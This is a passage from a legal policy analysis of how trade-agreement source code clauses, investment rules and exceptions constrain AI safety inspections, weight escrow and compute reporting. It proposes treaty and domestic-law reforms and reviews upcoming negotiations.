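Norland has one further argument under the CPTPP's e-commerce chapter, which does not apply to information that a government holds or to measures about collecting that information. When the original Trans-Pacific Partnership was released, Public Citizen noted that this exclusion made the chapter narrower than expected. Britain's agreement with Australia expressly applies the same exclusion to its source code article.

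A panel would probably read those words narrowly. Taken literally, they would permit almost any inspection, including the demands that the source code clause is meant to stop, because code becomes information the government holds as soon as an inspector has a copy. They are more useful for compute reports, which resemble the statistics and tax returns that governments ordinarily collect. They would not protect the two thresholds from challenge under the services and investment chapters, which have their own rules against discrimination, because the exclusion applies only to the e-commerce chapter.

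### The redrafted law

Norland's lawyers could make these changes.

| Change | Treaty problem it addresses | Safety value lost |
|---|---|---|
| Only a named regulator may demand access, and outside experts work for it | Exceptions that cover only a "regulatory body" | None, if it can hire the experts it needs |
| A separate order names each model and the code inspectors need | The word "specific" | Some, because inspectors cannot browse |
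| Inspectors test on the developer's premises, where the developer also keeps a sealed copy of the weights | Bans on transferring technology | The most of any change, because the developer controls the machines and the copy |
| The regulator handles code securely, and officials who leak it face prison | Duties to protect trade secrets | None, and theft becomes less likely |
| The threshold is 10^25 operations for everyone | Bans on discrimination | None, and the law now covers more local models |
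| The regulator records why lighter tests would fall short | The necessity test in the general exceptions | Little beyond staff time |
| The developer receives notice of an inspection | Fair and equitable treatment | Some, because it has time to hide things |
| The developer can appeal to a court | Fair and equitable treatment | None, if the model stays off the market meanwhile |

Norland can recover some of what it loses. It could let inspectors arrive without notice if they have evidence of tampering and a judge agrees. It could also require the developer to preserve its code, so that inspectors who asked for the wrong file can ask again. An appeal needs a deadline, perhaps 30 days, because a developer with a good case would otherwise lose months of sales.

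The independent copy of the weights is the hardest to replace, because a developer could destroy a copy that it keeps itself. Norland could still require a split-key deposit for the few models that do worst in testing and accept the higher legal risk.

Under the redrafted law, ten of the twelve risk ratings are low. Testing before release remains a moderate risk under the CPTPP, because that agreement gives regulators no stated right to see source code. Norland could reduce this risk by making release depend only on test results. It would fine a developer that refused an order for code but let it keep selling. A rich developer might then pay the fine and withhold the code. If the regulator refused approval because it could not trust a test without seeing the code, the developer would argue that access to the code had again become a condition of sale.

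The other exception is testing under an ART, which remains a high risk. Inspectors who study a model on the developer's premises still have access to a technology, and the ART's exception for inspections mentions only source code and algorithms. The Malaysian text, published by The American Presidency Project, recognises each side's rights under the WTO agreements, including the rights to protect essential security and to "pursue other public policy objectives". Malaysia could cite this clause to argue for a narrow reading of the ban, but the clause preserves WTO rights and does not clearly excuse a breach of the ART itself. Malaysia may also request "reasonable modifications", which the United States must consider in good faith, or leave the agreement on 180 days' notice.

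### Rewriting or dropping the source code clause

Jones and colleagues set out two ways to reform source code clauses and prefer the more drastic one, which is to stop including them. Governments would instead rely on the trade-secret articles that many trade agreements already contain. Those articles would forbid acquiring, disclosing or using source code only when this is done in ways "contrary to honest commercial practices", and would expressly exempt regulation that addresses risks from AI.

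Under this option, a company could defend its code in court itself, whereas only its government can invoke a source code clause. But Jones and colleagues concede that the protection would depend on how well the other country's law works in practice. Dropping the clause would also leave in place the investment chapters' bans on forced technology transfer, which are the larger obstacle to weight escrow.

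Jones and colleagues' second option is to keep the clause but define source code narrowly and widen the exceptions. The definition would exclude the interfaces outsiders use to query a model. The exception would cover assessments "by or on behalf of a regulatory body", which would protect a private auditor working for the government. They also want to allow laws that require disclosure to researchers, consumers and trade unions, and laws that require it in disputes that go to arbitration or mediation instead of court.

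For frontier AI, the definition should also state that model weights are not source code. Otherwise, developers and regulators could spend years litigating the point. Trade-secret law would still protect the weights. The drawback of a list of exceptions is that negotiators have to guess what inspectors will need. *Source code provisions and evolving exceptions in economic agreements* (Hsu, 2025) examines how negotiators have already had to revise these lists as AI developed.

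A general carve-out would avoid the guessing. The EU's agreement with New Zealand lets each side adopt the measures "it deems appropriate" to protect personal data and privacy, and nothing in the agreement affects that protection. Jones and colleagues suggest a similar carve-out for AI. Because it would apply to the whole agreement, it could also provide an exception to a ban on forced technology transfer, and it would leave most of the judgment to the regulating government.

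They also suggest an article obliging governments to "uphold and respect the right to regulate" AI risks. That would help a government less in a dispute, because a panel could decide that the parties had agreed to limit that right in the source code clause.

### Changes that need no new treaty text

Governments can agree on what a treaty's existing words mean. In July 2001 the three NAFTA governments declared that the treaty's promise of fair and equitable treatment required no more than the minimum standard in customary international law. Later tribunals mostly followed the declaration, although one suggested it was really an amendment. The USMCA governments could similarly declare that an inspection is "specific" if a written order names the model, even when a standing law requires the regulator to inspect every model. They could not plausibly declare that inference code falls outside the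 term "source code".

One government's interpretation of a treaty carries much less weight than one agreed by all its parties. Canada Gazette's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* (2020) sets out Canada's understanding of the agreement chapter by chapter, but it does not bind Japan or Britain.

Two members of a larger agreement can also use a side letter to change how it applies between them. When Britain joined the CPTPP, it agreed with New Zealand that investors from one country could not use the agreement's ISDS provisions against the other's government. Canada and Japan could similarly promise not to challenge each other's safety inspections, though their letter would not prevent a complaint from the United States.

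Governments could also exclude AI safety measures from ISDS altogether. The CPTPP already allows a government to block investors' claims against its tobacco controls, and an amendment could extend that rule to AI. AI safety measures are harder to define than tobacco controls, and a minister might describe almost any restriction on a foreign technology company as one. To prevent this, the text could limit the exclusion to testing, weight escrow and compute reporting for models above a stated threshold. Other governments could still bring trade disputes over those duties.

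### Safety as a pretext

Defenders of source code clauses reasonably object that a government could use wide exceptions to extract technology in the name of safety. China described its 2014 demands on banks' suppliers as a security measure.

USMCA's digital rules do not cover government purchasing, and ITIF says all three members misuse this exclusion by using purchasing requirements to make companies store data in the country. ITIF wants the exclusion to apply only if a government shows that it needs the data in the country to protect sensitive information and the other two governments do not object. Requiring a government to show need would also be reasonable for AI inspection, but letting the other members object would give the United States a veto over Canada's inspections of OpenAI.

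Jones and colleagues reply that there is little compelling evidence that the clauses protect companies, because the governments that force disclosure have not signed them. This is a fair point about China, but it does not show that the clauses have no effect. Without them, some governments that signed might have demanded disclosure, and demands that were never made are hard to count.

Treaty exceptions for safety inspection can have conditions. A treaty could let a government decide how much safety it wants but forbid it to use the weights or code for any purpose other than safety, or to pass them to any company, including a state-owned one. It could also require the government to treat foreign and local developers equally. A dispute panel could check whether the government met these conditions without judging its view of the danger. The EU's wording on personal data includes no such conditions,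 so negotiators would have to add them to a version for AI. Because a panel's ruling cannot undo a leak, they should also make it harder to justify taking a copy of the weights or code than inspecting them on site.

### Which negotiations offer an opening?

The CPTPP offers the best chance. On 27 November 2026 its members agreed to negotiate updates to several chapters, including the one on e-commerce, according to Tuoi Tre News' *CPTPP opens accession talks with UAE, Indonesia and Philippines* (2026). That decision was based on recommendations in the UK government's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) General Review Report* (2025), which include adding provisions on AI and upgrading existing rules, including those on data flows, cybersecurity and consumer protection. Source code is not among the rules listed for upgrading, so a member that wants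 to change the source code rule, Article 14.17, will have to raise the issue itself.

The same recommendations include technical discussions on a joint declaration about the minimum standard of treatment, non-discrimination and the right to regulate. If members agree on a declaration, including a sentence about safety inspection would help a government defend itself against investors' claims without waiting for a treaty amendment.

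Members also agreed to open accession talks with Indonesia, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates. Public Citizen points out that each country can list measures that depart from some of the agreement's obligations, including the source code rule. A country joining now could therefore ask to list AI inspection, though existing members would have to agree.

USMCA's yearly reviews are less likely to produce a wider exception. Canada and Mexico want the extension that the United States declined in July, so the United States can demand more than it concedes. American companies would probably oppose an exception that let Canada see more of their code. But the United States may want one itself if Congress passes the SAFE AI Act and the Act's resident evaluators need continuous access to a Canadian developer's code.

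The EU and Canada have finished negotiating their digital agreement, and their lawyers are now checking the text. According to Digital Watch's *EU and Canada begin negotiations on a digital trade agreement*, the talks aimed to prevent forced transfers of source code. Kroet (2026) reported in *EU, Canada aiming to conclude digital trade agreement by Oct 29-30 summit* that the two sides had still not settled this issue in August.

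A legal check normally corrects wording without changing what was agreed. But in February 2016 the EU and Canada used this stage to replace the investor arbitration in their general trade agreement with a permanent tribunal. Adding a definition of source code would be a much smaller change. The European Parliament could press for one, because it has to approve the agreement.

Thailand has not yet signed its ART, so it too could still ask for an inspection exception that covers everything the ban covers. That would be easier than asking for a modification after signing.

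### Could a safety treaty override trade promises?

A later treaty on AI safety could override earlier trade promises between countries that belonged to both. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would require audits of models above a compute threshold, and of their developers' security and governance. National AI safety institutes would jointly oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. If Norland and Japan joined such a treaty, and Japan then complained under the CPTPP that Norland had inspected a Japanese developer's source code, Norland could argue that the later treaty overrode the CPTPP promise.

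When two treaties on the same subject conflict, Article 30 of the Vienna Convention gives priority to the later one between countries that belong to both. Japan could argue that a safety treaty and a trade agreement deal with different subjects. If the safety treaty merely permits inspections, Japan could also argue that the treaties don't conflict, since Norland could obey both by not inspecting. The safety treaty should therefore require inspections and state that it prevails over earlier trade and investment agreements. It should also mention investors' claims, because a Japanese company might otherwise bring one under the CPTPP even though Japan had accepted the inspection.

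A priority clause might not be enough at the WTO. In 2015 the Appellate Body found that a trade agreement between Peru and Guatemala, which was not yet in force, did not change their WTO duties. It pointed to the WTO's own procedures for amendments and waivers. A WTO panel might treat a safety treaty the same way.

A safety treaty would not bind countries that stayed out of it, because a treaty cannot take away another country's rights without its consent. If the United States did not join, Norland would still have to keep every promise it made to the United States in their trade agreements. When the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the EU's handling of genetically modified crops, the EU cited the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on the safety of such organisms. The United States had not joined the protocol, and in 2006 the WTO panel decided that it did not have to take the protocol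 into account.

Norland could try to persuade the United States to give the safety treaty priority in their trade agreement, even if the United States doesn't join the safety treaty itself. Article 1.3 of USMCA offers a model. It lets members take measures they need to comply with certain environmental treaties, including the one on trade in endangered species, unless the measure is mainly a disguised trade restriction. Adding an AI safety treaty to that list would protect Canada's inspections of OpenAI, but only if the United States agreed to the amendment.
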